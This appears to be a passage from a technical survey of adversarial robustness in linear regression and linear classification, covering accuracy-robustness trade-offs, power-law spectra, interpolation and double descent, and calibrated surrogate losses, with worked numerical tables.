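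That stopping point can be misleading. For isotropic features and Euclidean attacks, w(λ) is w0/(1 + λ), so ε_free = r²/(1 + r²), or 0.2 at r = 0.5. Without noise, w0 is already optimal at that budget, so robustness is free at every accuracy level, not only above 0.2. In the noisy example, going beyond 0.2 still lowers the adversarial risk from 1.85 to 1.76. (In this setting the surrogate of the best ε-accurate predictor is σ² + V(ε² + (1 − ε)²r²) for ε up to ε_free. Dohmatob and Scetbon's appendix states the result with r² capped at 1, which is wrong for strong attacks, but the proof derives it without the cap.)

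Their appendix also contains an argument that shows when a large trade-off is possible. Define

η = ‖Σw0‖·‖w0‖∗ / V,

where ‖Σw0‖ is measured in the attack norm. This number is at least 1. Projecting any w onto the line through w0 gives a multiple of w0 that is at least as accurate and has a dual norm at most η times as large. The best multiple of w0 is thus within a factor of η² of the best ε-accurate predictor. When η is close to 1, the only real choice is between w0 and weights near zero. A predictor that is both useful and much more robust than w0 can exist only if η is large.

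### A power law worked through

Dohmatob and Scetbon's main example of such a problem has a Euclidean attack and features whose variances fall off quickly. The k-th principal direction of Σ has variance k^(−β), with β > 1, and the squared component of w0 in that direction is k^(−ν), with ν ≥ 0.

The early-stopping example from earlier is the case β = 2 and ν = 0, where the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and every component of w0 is 1. Suppose for now that there is no label noise and that the number of directions is infinite instead of 10,000. The signal variance V is then π²/6, about 1.64, but the Euclidean norm of w0 is infinite, so its adversarial risk is infinite under any attack.

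The path consists of ridge solutions, which keep the fraction 1/(1 + λk²) of the k-th component. Replacing sums with integrals gives, for small λ,

a(λ)² = Σₖ λ²k²/(1 + λk²)² ≈ (π/4)√λ,

‖w(λ)‖² = Σₖ 1/(1 + λk²)² ≈ (π/4)/√λ.

The surrogate along the path is therefore (π/4)(√λ + r²/√λ). It is lowest at λ = r², where it equals πr/2, so the lowest adversarial risk is of order r.

An accuracy limit forces λ to be smaller. Setting (π/4)√λ equal to ε²π²/6 gives √λ = 2πε²/3, and the surrogate becomes

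(π²/6)ε² + (3/8)r²/ε².

This is of order ε² + r²/ε². At r = ε = 0.01, the lowest adversarial risk overall is of order 0.01, but for ε-accurate predictors it is of order 1. The attack is small, since the root-mean-square length of an input is about 1.28. With the constants included, the best adversarial risks at r = 0.01 are as follows:

| ε | Signal lost | a² | B² | Lowest adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
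| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.375 | 0.388 |
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.0007 | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.0041 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| 0.069 | 0.48% | 0.0079 | 0.0078 | 0.028 |

The last row is at ε_free = √(3r/2π), and relaxing the limit further brings no improvement. A predictor that captures 99.99% of the signal has at least 14 times the adversarial risk of one that captures 99.5%. Accuracy and robustness conflict sharply here, but only over the last half per cent of the signal. The low-variance directions again account for most of the length of w0 but little of the signal.

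Label noise makes the difference less dramatic. With σ = 1, the lowest adversarial risk is about 2.35 for ε = 0.01 and about 1.10 without an accuracy limit.

### The transition at coefficients of 1/k

For other exponents, w(λ) keeps roughly the first m = λ^(−1/β) components and largely drops the rest. Its squared length is of the same order as the sum of k^(−ν) for k up to m. If ν < 1, this sum grows like a power of m, so more accuracy means much longer weights. If ν = 1, it grows like log m. If ν > 1, the sum converges and w0 has finite length, so its adversarial risk without noise is of order r². No other predictor achieves a lower order for small r, because the first direction alone contributes a term of order r² to the lowest surrogate value.

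The orders of magnitude follow from the definitions, with θ = (1 − ν)/β and σ² to be added to each risk:

| Squared components of w0 | Robustness is free for ε above | Lowest risk | Lowest risk for smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν < 1 | r^(1−θ) | r^(2−2θ) | ε² + r²·ε^(−2θ/(1−θ)) |
| ν = 1 | r | r²·log(1/r) | ε² + r²·log(1/ε) |
| ν > 1 | 0 | r² | r² |

Dohmatob and Scetbon's table lists the squares of these thresholds. In the worked example, its entry would be 0.01 instead of about 0.07, so a predictor with ε = 0.01 would wrongly count as having free robustness. The threshold and penalty that the table lists for ν = 1 are those for ν = β + 1. The appendix derives the correct threshold for ν < 1.

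They test the transition by repeating their least-squares experiment with 10,000 features and several values of ν, at both β = 2 and β = 1.4. As the sample grows, the risk of the fitted weights again approaches that of w0. They report that w0's risk is close to the lowest possible when ν > 1 and far above it when ν ≤ 1.

How far above depends strongly on ν and the budget. For 10,000 features, β = 2, r = 0.01 and no noise, the formulas give:

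| ν | Risk of w0 | Lowest risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.028 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.00098 | 0.00067 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | 1 |

At ν = 2, w0 is exactly optimal. At ν = 1, the difference is only logarithmic and hard to see at this budget. The simulations at ν = 1 use larger budgets, set by r = 1/√log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01 this gives r = 0.47, where the risk of w0 is at least about four times the lowest risk.

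### An estimate for images of digits and clothes

Dohmatob and Scetbon apply the power-law result to kernel regression, which fits a linear predictor to a large, often infinite, set of transformed features. They use kernel regression to draw conclusions about neural networks because some very wide networks behave like it.

They take the exponents from Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, who estimated them for two image data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes). The tasks were to tell even digits from odd ones and T-shirts from coats. Cui and colleagues describe the label by a source exponent h, which is larger when the label depends mostly on high-variance directions. In the notation used here,

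ν = 1 + β(2h − 1),

so ν is below 1 whenever h is below 1/2.

| Data set | β | h | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.038 |
| MNIST | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Dohmatob and Scetbon assign 0.038 to MNIST and 0.16 to FashionMNIST, but the fitted values imply the reverse. The swap does not change their conclusion, since both numbers are well below 1 and the theory predicts an unavoidable trade-off for both tasks. For FashionMNIST, the lowest adversarial risk would fall only as r^0.52, so reducing the budget by a factor of 100 would reduce the risk by a factor of about 11, compared with 10,000 if ν were above 1.

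This prediction comes from fitted exponents, not from attacks on a trained model. Cui and colleagues caution that there is no firm reason to expect real data to follow a power law, and that the estimates vary slightly with the fitting procedure. The choice of kernel matters more than the fitting procedure. For the same MNIST task with a different standard kernel, their exponents give ν ≈ −0.33, outside the range that Dohmatob and Scetbon consider.

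The theory also measures the attack in the transformed features, whereas someone attacking an image classifier changes pixels. Many small changes to the transformed features don't correspond to any image. An attacker limited to real images may therefore do much less damage than the theory predicts, so the estimate is a poor guide to how robust such a classifier would be in practice.

### Exact curves and constant factors

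Along the frontier that Javanmard and colleagues plot for r = 0.5, the adversarial risk falls from 2.05 to 1.76, a factor of 1.16. The surrogate's guarantee allows a factor of 1.80, so this trade-off is too small to show up in a constant-factor analysis. By that standard, w0 is near-optimal and robustness requires no loss of accuracy.

Exact results can also show patterns that order-of-magnitude estimates miss. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) derives frontiers between standard and adversarial risk for linear regression with correlated features, under an attacker whose budget limits how far the whole data distribution can move. At the most robust end of the frontier, both risks rise and then fall as the correlation increases.

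But exact results tend to be harder to extend. The five-number optimisation of Javanmard and colleagues covers isotropic features and Euclidean attacks, and they note that correlated features would need a more involved derivation. Sabelli obtains exact limits for general covariance matrices, including those with power-law spectra, but again only for Euclidean attacks, and computing the limits requires solving a fixed-point equation. With the surrogate, it is easy to see that the behaviour changes at ν = 1 and to trace the change to the length of w0.

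Dohmatob and Scetbon note in their preprint that their analysis applies to any linear predictor with a given accuracy, regardless of how it was trained. In the worked power-law example, no training method can produce a predictor that captures 99.99% of the signal and has an adversarial risk below 0.375 at r = 0.01. Because the analysis doesn't depend on the training method, it doesn't give the number of samples a method needs to reach a given point on the frontier, which the asymptotic formulas of Javanmard and colleagues can provide for isotropic features.

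## Models with more features than samples

When a model has more features (d) than training samples (n), the sample usually cannot determine the weights. Infinitely many weight vectors reproduce every training label exactly, noise included, which statisticians call interpolation. The usual choice among them is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest Euclidean length:

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

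where the rows of X are the training inputs and y lists their labels. Ridge regression approaches ŵ as its penalty tends to zero, and gradient descent on the training error converges to it from zero weights. Adversarial training against Euclidean attacks also returns ŵ if its budget is small enough, as *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* proves.

Interpolating noisy labels leads to bad predictions when the number of features d is near the number of samples n. When d = n, only one weight vector fits the data exactly, and it has to be very long to reproduce the noise. With more features there are more exact fits, and the shortest of them can be much shorter. As features are added, the test error therefore often falls at first, rises to a peak near d = n, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

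### Adversarial risk from two known quantities

With the squared-norm surrogate, Ribeiro and Schön derive double descent under attack from known results, with no new analysis of the attack. For isotropic features, large n and d, and least squares when d < n, the two quantities that the surrogate needs are as follows:

| | Standard risk A² | Squared length of ŵ |
|---|---|---|
| d < n | σ²n/(n − d) | ‖w0‖² + σ²d/(n − d) |
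| d > n | ‖w0‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n) + σ² | ‖w0‖²n/d + σ²n/(d − n) |

When d > n, the noiseless part of ŵ is the projection of w0 onto the n directions that the training inputs span. If those directions are random, the projection keeps a fraction n/d of the squared length of w0. The terms with d − n in the denominator come from fitting the noise, which requires smaller weights as d − n grows.

Both columns grow without limit at d = n if there is label noise, and the adversarial risk must do the same for any positive budget. Ribeiro and Schön plot the case ‖w0‖² = 2 and σ² = 1. With r = 2 and Gaussian data, the exact formula gives these adversarial risks:

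| Features per sample | A² | ‖ŵ‖² | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 21.8 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 87.5 |
| 1.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 2.85 | 0.65 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 2.95 | 0.15 | 5.7 |

As the number of features per sample rises from 5 to 20, the standard risk rises slightly while the adversarial risk falls by two fifths. Both adversarial risks are below 13.5, the adversarial risk of the weights that generated the data, but the zero predictor has a risk of only 3. Extra features make this model more robust because ŵ shrinks towards zero. At 20 features per sample, the model predicts barely better than the zero predictor even without an attack.

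The paper's simulations, which use 300 training samples, closely follow the asymptotic bounds. At five features per sample, the two surrogates are 5.4 and 10.9. They differ by almost the maximum factor of 2 because A and B are nearly equal there.

Such bounds can show whether the adversarial risk diverges, but they don't reliably show where it reaches a minimum. In this example, the standard risk has a minimum at about 3.4 features per sample. (The general formula is ‖w0‖/(‖w0‖ − σ); the paper has a plus sign in the denominator, which would put the minimum below one feature per sample.) With r = 0.5, the squared-norm surrogate is 3.01 at 5 features per sample, falls to a minimum of 2.99 at about 11.5, and then rises towards 3. The adversarial risk falls throughout, from 4.10 at 5 features per sample to 3.70 at 11.5, and eventually to 3. Minimising the surrogate would mean stopping at about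 11.5 features per sample, but only because the surrogate omits the cross term, which is still shrinking there.

### The scale of the features

The risk under sup-norm attacks depends on the ℓ1 norm of ŵ. Ribeiro and Schön had no exact formula for this norm, so they bounded it between ‖ŵ‖ and √d·‖ŵ‖, which leaves a factor of d between the bounds on B². Their simulated values lie close to the upper bound, and they conjectured from simulations that the noiseless part of ŵ has an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8·√n·‖w0‖.

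When the features are Gaussian and d is much larger than n, symmetry makes the direction of ŵ almost uniformly random. Its entries therefore resemble independent Gaussian draws, and their absolute values add up to about √(2/π)·√d·‖ŵ‖. The constant 0.8 is this √(2/π), which also appears in the Gaussian formula for the risk.

When the features have variance 1, ‖ŵ‖ falls like 1/√d as d grows, so more features reduce the damage from Euclidean attacks. The damage from sup-norm attacks levels off because it includes an extra factor of √d, which cancels the decline in ‖ŵ‖.

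Dividing every feature by a constant multiplies the weights by the same constant. The predictions stay the same, but an attack with an unchanged budget becomes more powerful. Ribeiro and Schön consider two such rescalings. Write K for n(‖w0‖² + σ²), with w0 in the original units. When d is much larger than n, the norms are approximately:

| Variance of each feature | Held constant as d grows | Squared Euclidean norm | Squared ℓ1 norm |
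|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | size of a typical feature | K/d | 0.64K |
| 1/log d | size of the largest feature | K·log d/d | 0.64K·log d |
| 1/d | length of the input | K | 0.64K·d |

With variance 1/d, the risk under sup-norm attacks grows in proportion to d, while the Euclidean norm levels off instead of approaching zero. Extra features therefore affect the two attacks differently under every scaling.

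In the isotropic model, the standard risk tends to be lower with fewer features, so a modeller could often avoid the problem by using fewer. Ribeiro and Schön therefore add a model in which extra features improve predictions. The label depends on 20 hidden variables, and every feature is a noisy mixture of them, so each additional feature adds information about the label. They fit ŵ to 200 samples and attack with r = 0.1. The standard risk and the risk under Euclidean attacks both keep falling as d grows beyond n. Under sup-norm attacks, the risk grows linearly with d if the features are scaled to keep the length of the input constant, but stays roughly flat if they are scaled to keep the size of the largest feature constant. The upper and lower bounds in the plots use the measured norms, so they differ by at most a factor of 2.

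The linear growth is due as much to the attack budget as to the model. With 2,000 features and the first scaling, a typical feature has size √(2/2000) ≈ 0.03, so a sup-norm attack with r = 0.1 can move every feature by about three times its typical size. A Euclidean attack with the same r moves the whole input by only 7% of its length. Ribeiro and Schön point out this mismatch and say that it is often hidden in influential earlier examples of brittle linear models.

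Regularisation helps only if it penalises the right norm. In the same model with inputs of constant length, the ℓ1 norm of ridge solutions grows with d whatever the penalty strength. The lasso and adversarial training against sup-norm attacks prevent this growth, but for large enough d the lasso shrinks all its weights to zero.

### Many faint copies of the label

An example with weak features shows the same effect without any training. The label y is Gaussian with variance 1, and feature j is

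xⱼ = (y + uⱼ)/√d,

where the uⱼ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Each feature is a faint copy of the label, with conditional mean y/√d and conditional variance 1/d. The paper prints the mean as y/η and the variance as 1/η, with η = 1/√d. Its results require η = √d, and 1/η must be the standard deviation.

Giving every feature the weight 1/√d averages out the noise. The prediction is y plus noise of variance 1/d, so the standard risk is 1/d. (The exact optimum is √d/(d + 1) per feature, with risk 1/(d + 1).) The weights have Euclidean norm 1 for every d, but their ℓ1 norm is √d. With r = 0.001, the risks are:

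| d | Typical feature size | Standard risk | Euclidean attack | Sup-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.0102 | 0.0117 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.0117 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.000001 | 0.0000036 | 1.00 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00014 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000012 | 100 |

At d = 10,000, a sup-norm attack that moves each feature by 7% of its typical size multiplies the risk by 117, while a Euclidean attack raises it by 17%. Under sup-norm attacks in this example, A = 1/√d and B = r√d, so the cross term is the same for every d. The risk and both surrogates are therefore lowest at the same point, d = 1/r, or 1,000 features.

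The sup-norm risk diverges only because r stays fixed while the features shrink. At d = 100,000,000, the attacker can move each feature by seven times its typical size. If r is instead 7% of a feature's typical size, B is 0.1 for every d. The risk under attack then falls from 0.036 at d = 100 towards 0.01 as d grows, although it becomes an ever larger multiple of the standard risk.

Moving every feature by r in the same direction has the same effect on the input as changing y by r√d. With a million features and r = 0.001, this change equals one standard deviation of the label. Even the most robust weights then have a risk of about 0.90, compared with 1 for predicting zero, so overfitting does not explain the high risk either.

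### Harmless noise that an attacker can use

Unlike in the earlier cases, extra features can do lasting harm under Euclidean attacks when their variances are unequal. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study benign overfitting, in which ŵ fits noisy labels exactly but its standard risk still approaches σ², the lowest possible value. They prove that in this setting, unless the noise is very small, the adversarial risk of ŵ under a Euclidean attack with any fixed budget tends to infinity as the sample grows, even though the length of w0 is finite. Their proof uses the same two-sided bound as Ribeiro and Schön and a lower bound on the length of ŵ.

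The mechanism depends on a large number of low-variance directions with total variance T. The part of each training input in these directions has squared length of about T and is nearly orthogonal to the corresponding part of every other input. Adding a small multiple of this part to the weights can therefore fit the noise in that sample while barely changing the predictions at the others. Doing this for all n samples adds about nσ²/T to the squared length of the weights, where σ² is the noise variance. The added weights are nearly orthogonal to fresh inputs too, so the standard risk hardly changes, but an attacker can move an input directly along them.

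Suppose one feature has variance 1 and generating weight 1, and a million others have variance 0.00001 and generating weight 0. With n = 1,000 and σ = 1, T is 10 and ŵ has squared length of about 101, compared with 1 for w0. Let r = 0.1, about 3% of the length of a typical input. Measured against noiseless labels, as Hao and Zhang do, the risks are approximately:

| Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
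|---|---|---|
| generating weights | 0 | 0.01 |
| minimum-norm solution | 0.002 | 1.09 |
| ridge, penalty 100 | 0.011 | 0.05 |

Ridge regression here adds the penalty times ‖w‖² to the sum of squared training errors. The minimum-norm solution predicts almost perfectly without an attack, but under attack it does worse than always predicting zero, which has risk 1.

The quantity nσ²/T also explains the effect of scaling in the isotropic model. When d is much larger than n, T is about d for features of variance 1, so the noise's contribution vanishes as features are added. With variance 1/d, T is about 1, and the contribution stays near nσ². More data can also hurt, because doubling n roughly doubles the noise's contribution if T stays fixed and the predictor keeps interpolating.

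If r²‖ŵ‖² diverges, so does the adversarial risk of every other linear interpolator, because the adversarial risk of weights w is at least r²‖w‖² and ŵ has the smallest Euclidean norm of all weights that fit the training data exactly.

Ridge regression does better in the table because it doesn't interpolate, but it gives up some accuracy. Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions including variances and generating weights that fall off slowly, no ridge penalty can both keep the adversarial risk bounded and match how fast the excess standard risk of ŵ tends to zero. A ridge solution with bounded adversarial risk can still approach perfect accuracy, but more slowly. When the variances or weights fall off quickly, a predictor that uses only the leading directions can be both accurate and robust.

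### Interpolation without noise

Without label noise, ŵ is a projection of w0 and cannot be longer than w0, so the explosion cannot happen. Interpolation can still be a mistake. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Țifrea et al., 2021) compares ŵ with ridge regression on isotropic Gaussian features, with ‖w0‖ = 1.

The attacker here can use only perturbations δ that have length at most r and satisfy w0ᵀδ = 0, where w0 is the vector of generating weights. These perturbations never change the true value w0ᵀx, so there is no question of whether the label should change with the input. The attacker can exploit only the part of w orthogonal to w0, so B, the largest change it can cause in the prediction wᵀx, is r times the length of that part. The generating weights have no such part, so their adversarial risk is zero when the labels are noiseless.

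For large n and d, Donhauser and colleagues derive the exact risk of every ridge solution, and simulations with 1,000 samples closely match it. They plot r = 0.4 with noise variances of 0 and 0.2. At two points on these curves, their formula gives:

| Features per sample | Noise variance | Adversarial risk of ŵ | Lowest with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
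| 5 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.99 |

Always predicting zero has risk 1. Ridge regression lowers risk in every row, including those without noise, though the gains are modest without noise. At five features per sample, the best ridge solution is only 2% better than always predicting zero.

As in the earlier Euclidean examples with label noise, a little shrinkage lowers B with almost no loss of accuracy if A is positive. Here A is positive even without label noise, because the sample does not determine all of w0, and the part missing from ŵ acts like noise.

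Early stopping can also prevent interpolation, and Donhauser and colleagues observe gains from it similar to those from the ridge penalty, including in shallow neural networks trained on images of the digits 1 and 3. They leave a proof for future work. In classification with 8,000 features and 1,000 samples, even flipping a moderate share of the training labels lowered the adversarial risk, because the classifier could no longer fit them all. They do not recommend this, since a well-chosen ridge penalty worked better.

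Interpolation and robustness are sometimes compatible. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can also overfit benignly. Hao and Zhang attribute the difference from their own result to the low noise level in that setting.

### Predictors that are not linear

The results for linear models leave open whether a more flexible predictor could interpolate safely. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that none can when the labels contain Gaussian noise and the true relationship is only known to be smooth. The result covers every method that fits all training labels exactly, or to within a fixed multiple of σ.

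A flexible interpolator can confine the effect of the noise to a tiny neighbourhood of each training input, so it almost never affects ordinary test inputs. An attacker only has to move a test input to the nearest training input to expose it to the noise. With n samples and a fixed number of features d, neighbouring inputs are typically a distance of order n^(−1/d) apart. Once the perturbation budget r reaches that order, the worst-case adversarial risk of any interpolator no longer tends to zero. More data brings the training inputs closer together, so a fixed budget eventually becomes large enough for this attack.

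In one simulation with 80 samples and a single feature between −2 and 2, a standard smoothing method has a median error of 0.072 without an attack and 0.158 under an attack with r = 0.05. An interpolating variant has a similar median error without an attack, 0.093, but its error rises to 0.827 under the same attack.

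## Linear classifiers, where the surrogates change

The surrogates A² + B² and (A + B)² are for squared loss. In classification, the label y is +1 or −1, and a linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of wᵀx. The dual norm of w still determines how far an attacker can move wᵀx. But the risk is now the share of wrong predictions, so its surrogate needs a different form and a different kind of guarantee.

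### The reduced margin

The margin of an input is y·wᵀx. It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size is how far wᵀx must move to change the answer. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y·δᵀw, which can be as low as −r‖w‖∗, so the strongest attack lowers the margin by exactly B = r‖w‖∗ at every input. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) prove this as a lemma in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, where a halfspace is a linear classifier.

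The worst perturbation is −r·y·v, where v has size 1 and vᵀw = ‖w‖∗ as before. It depends on the label but not on the input, whereas in regression the attacker has to know the sign of each residual. The attacker can optimally shift every positive example by −rv and every negative one by +rv, which moves the two classes towards each other.

Now take any loss ℓ that decreases as the margin grows. Its worst value is the loss at the reduced margin:

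ℓ(y·wᵀx − r‖w‖∗).

For the logistic loss, this is log(1 + exp(−y·wᵀx + r‖w‖∗)). With w = (3, −4), x = (1, 1) and label −1, the margin is 1. A sup-norm attack with r = 0.1 lowers it to 0.3 and raises the logistic loss from 0.31 to 0.55. (Squared loss also penalises margins above 1, so it does not decrease throughout, and its worst value is still the one derived for regression.)

If ℓ is convex, the worst-case loss is also convex in w, by the same argument as for squared loss. Adversarial training with the logistic loss is therefore a convex problem for every attack norm.

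### The error rate for two Gaussian classes

An attacker can make the classifier err at x whenever the reduced margin is zero or less, if we count ties as errors. That condition is

y·wᵀx / ‖w‖∗ ≤ r.

The left-hand side is the distance from x to the decision boundary in the attack norm, counted as negative if x is on the wrong side. So the adversarial error rate is the share of inputs that are on the wrong side or within r of the boundary.

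Suppose that the inputs in each class are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, with mean μ for label +1 and −μ for label −1. The margin is then Gaussian in both classes, with mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

adversarial error rate = Φ((r‖w‖∗ − wᵀμ) / √(wᵀΣw)).

Take 100 independent features with variance 1 and mean 0.2, and let w = μ. Then the mean margin wᵀμ is 4, its standard deviation is 2, and the absolute weights add up to 20. Without an attack, the error rate is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. A sup-norm attack with r = 0.1 lowers the margin by B = 2 and raises the error rate to Φ(−1), or 15.9%. At r = 0.2, B equals the mean margin and the error rate is 50%. A Euclidean attack needs a budget of 1 to have the same effect as a sup-norm attack with r = 0.1.

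No classifier, linear or not, can exceed 50% accuracy at r = 0.2, because the attacker can give both classes the same distribution by moving every positive input by −μ and every negative one by +μ.

When the means differ in size, a better choice than w = μ exists. For independent features with variance 1 and a sup-norm attack, the reduced mean margin is at most

Σⱼ |wⱼ|·(|μⱼ| − r) ≤ ‖w‖·‖ST(μ; r)‖,

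where ST is soft-thresholding and the norms on the right are Euclidean. The weights w = ST(μ; r) attain the bound, so they have the lowest adversarial error rate of any linear classifier whenever some mean is larger than r. In regression the threshold depends on the error of the solution, but here it is simply r. Under a Euclidean attack, w = μ remains the best choice as long as r is below the length of μ.

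Suppose we add one strong feature with a mean of 2 to the hundred weak ones and set r = 0.2:

| Weights | Error rate, no attack | Error rate, sup-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.23% | 10.2% |
| strong feature only | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Soft-thresholding at 0.2 removes all the weak features. This makes the clean error rate ten times higher but cuts the adversarial error rate by almost two thirds.

### Why a penalty on the norm no longer works

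Doubling w doubles both the margin and B, so every prediction stays the same, with or without an attack. The obvious analogue of the squared-norm surrogate, the clean error rate plus r²‖w‖∗², would still increase because its penalty depends on the scale of w.

In the example with 100 equal features and r = 0.2, the classifier with weights cμ has an adversarial error rate of 50% for every positive c. The candidate surrogate is 0.023 + 16c², which is almost 0.023 for small c and grows without limit for large c, so no constant factor relates it to the adversarial error rate. Fixing ‖w‖∗ = 1 does not help, because the penalty is then r² for every classifier.

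A and B limit the increase in risk under squared loss, where the cross term is at most 2AB. But the increase in the error rate depends on how many correctly classified inputs are within r of the boundary, which can be none or all of them, whatever the clean error rate is.

Researchers therefore use losses that are never below the error they replace. The logistic loss divided by log 2 is positive everywhere and at least 1 whenever the margin is zero or less, so its average over the reduced margins is an upper bound on the adversarial error rate. The bound can be very loose. An input with a reduced margin of −10 counts as one error but has a loss of 14.4, so a few badly misclassified inputs can dominate the choice of w. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) points out that minimising such a bound need not minimise the adversarial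 error rate.

### Calibrated losses

Calibration is a test of a surrogate loss at one input at a time. Let p be the probability that the label of x is +1, and let a = wᵀx. The expected value of a surrogate φ at that input is

p·φ(a) + (1 − p)·φ(−a).

The loss φ is calibrated if, for every x and p, bringing this value close enough to its minimum over the permitted classifiers guarantees that the expected adversarial error at x is as close as we like to its own minimum.

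Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, study Euclidean attacks on linear classifiers with inputs of length at most 1 and weights of length 1, so B = r. They prove that no convex loss is calibrated in this setting.

The case p = 1/2 shows why. If |a| is at most r, the attacker can cause an error whichever label occurs, so the expected adversarial error is 1. If |a| is larger than r, the attacker succeeds for only one of the labels, so the expected error is 1/2. A good surrogate must therefore penalise values of a near zero. But if φ is convex, φ(a) + φ(−a) is convex and symmetric, so it has a minimum at a = 0, where the expected adversarial error is 1. The theorem still applies to adversarial training, which replaces φ(a) with φ(a − r), because φ(a − r) is also convex.

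Some nonconvex losses pass the test. For bounded, continuous, non-increasing losses that satisfy a further shape condition, Bao and colleagues show that calibration holds exactly when

φ(r) + φ(−r) > φ(a) + φ(−a) for every a above r and up to 1.

The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᵃ), fails because the sum is 1 for every a. Shifting it to the right by any positive amount β, to 1/(1 + e^(a−β)), makes it calibrated. With β = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the sum falls from 1.24 at a = 0.1 to 1.20 at a = 1. Adversarial training shifts the loss by r, so with the sigmoid loss it satisfies the condition automatically. The ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 between margins of −1 and 1, needs a shift between 1 − r and 1 + r. Adversarial training shifts it far enough only if r is above 1/2.

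Convex losses can also be calibrated if no input is too ambiguous. Suppose that |2p − 1| is at least some positive ξ at every input, an assumption known as Massart's noise condition. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − a), is then calibrated for every ξ, and the logistic loss is calibrated if ξ exceeds tanh(r/2). At r = 0.1, the condition for the logistic loss requires p to stay outside the range from about 47.5% to 52.5%.

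### From one input to a whole population

The results above come from a corrected version of the paper. The original defined calibration incorrectly, and Bao and colleagues rewrote the paper completely. The main theorems still hold with small changes, such as a narrower range of shifts for the ramp loss, and the corrected version adds the result under Massart's condition.

They also withdrew a claim that calibration guarantees consistency, the property that minimising the average surrogate loss over a population also minimises the adversarial error rate. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) had given a counterexample. Calibration allows the best classifier to differ from input to input, whereas a linear predictor must use the same w for every input.

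An example with one feature shows the problem. Let x be 0.2 for 60% of inputs, always with label +1, and 1 for the other 40%, always with label −1. The weight can be +1 or −1, and r = 0.1. The adversarial error rate is 40% for the weight +1 and 60% for the weight −1. With the calibrated sigmoid loss, shifted by 0.5, the average loss is 0.67 for the weight +1 and 0.55 for the weight −1. Minimising the loss therefore selects the worse classifier, even though at each input separately the loss is lower for the correct prediction. Every label here is certain, so Massart's condition holds but does not prevent the failure.

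Awasthi and colleagues proved that calibrated losses are consistent for linear classifiers under certain conditions, one of which is that the lowest possible adversarial error rate is zero. Bao and colleagues observe that Massart's condition then holds as well, so suitable convex losses are also consistent, which removes the argument for nonconvex losses in that case. In their corrected paper, they describe a full characterisation of consistency as an open problem.

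Their experiments give the calibrated losses mixed support. In two synthetic problems with two features, the adversarial error rate approaches its minimum under the ramp and sigmoid losses but not under the logistic loss. The hinge loss nearly reaches the minimum in one problem and fails in the other, where labels become uncertain more gradually near the boundary. They also train classifiers to tell the handwritten digit 0 from each other digit, with r = 0.1. These are four of the nine adversarial error rates in their main table:

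| Digits | Ramp | Sigmoid | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 32.1% |
| 0 and 2 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| 0 and 5 | 23.3% | 34.0% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
| 0 and 7 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.0% | 30.2% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the nonconvex losses, especially the ramp loss, do better. The ramp loss does have the best overall record, but the calibrated sigmoid loss has a higher error rate than the uncalibrated hinge loss in seven of the nine pairings. Much of the nonconvex losses' apparent advantage comes from how badly the logistic loss does.

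### Arbitrary labels make the problem hard

A learner has a finite sample and limited computing time, and the sample is the smaller obstacle. Montasser and colleagues note that on the order of d/ε² samples are enough to estimate the adversarial error rates of all linear classifiers to within ε, the same order as without an attack. Finding the classifier with the lowest adversarial error rate is harder, because the number of errors is not convex in w.

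*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) allows arbitrary labels and any distribution over inputs of size at most 1 in the attack norm. OPT is the lowest adversarial error rate of any linear classifier at budget r. Because reaching OPT is intractable here, the paper requires only that the learned classifier's error rate under a slightly smaller budget, say 0.9r, be at most 1.1·OPT plus a small ε.

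Their algorithm relies on an existing online learning method, which revises its weights after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes if some classifier handles all the samples robustly. One run goes as follows:

1. Give the online method a list of samples, empty at first, and take the weights that it returns.
2. Collect the training samples that these weights get wrong under attack.
3. Either stop and return the weights, with probability one half, or add a random sample from this collection to the list and start again, up to M + 1 times.

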